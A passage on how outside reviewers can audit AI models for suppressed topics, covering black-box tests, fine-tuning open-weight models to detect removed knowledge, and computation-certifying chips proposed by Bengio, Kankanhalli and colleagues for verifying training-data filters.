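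If the company refuses to cooperate, reviewers can still test its model from outside. Ball and Hackemann call for standard tests of what models suppress, covering many countries and kinds of information. Such tests can show that a model doesn't answer questions about a subject, but they can't easily show whether the cause is a training filter, refusal training or a screen. Reviewers can learn more from open-weight models, because they can run them without screens and measure how much fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge.

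Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe chips that could certify what computation someone ran, and where, while protecting trade secrets. They suggest using these chips to verify safety agreements between countries. A company might eventually be able to use them to prove that it had run an agreed filter on its training data without revealing the data, but making the chips efficient and installing them widely are still open problems. The certificate wouldn't show that the filter had removed the right documents, so experts would still need to examine samples.
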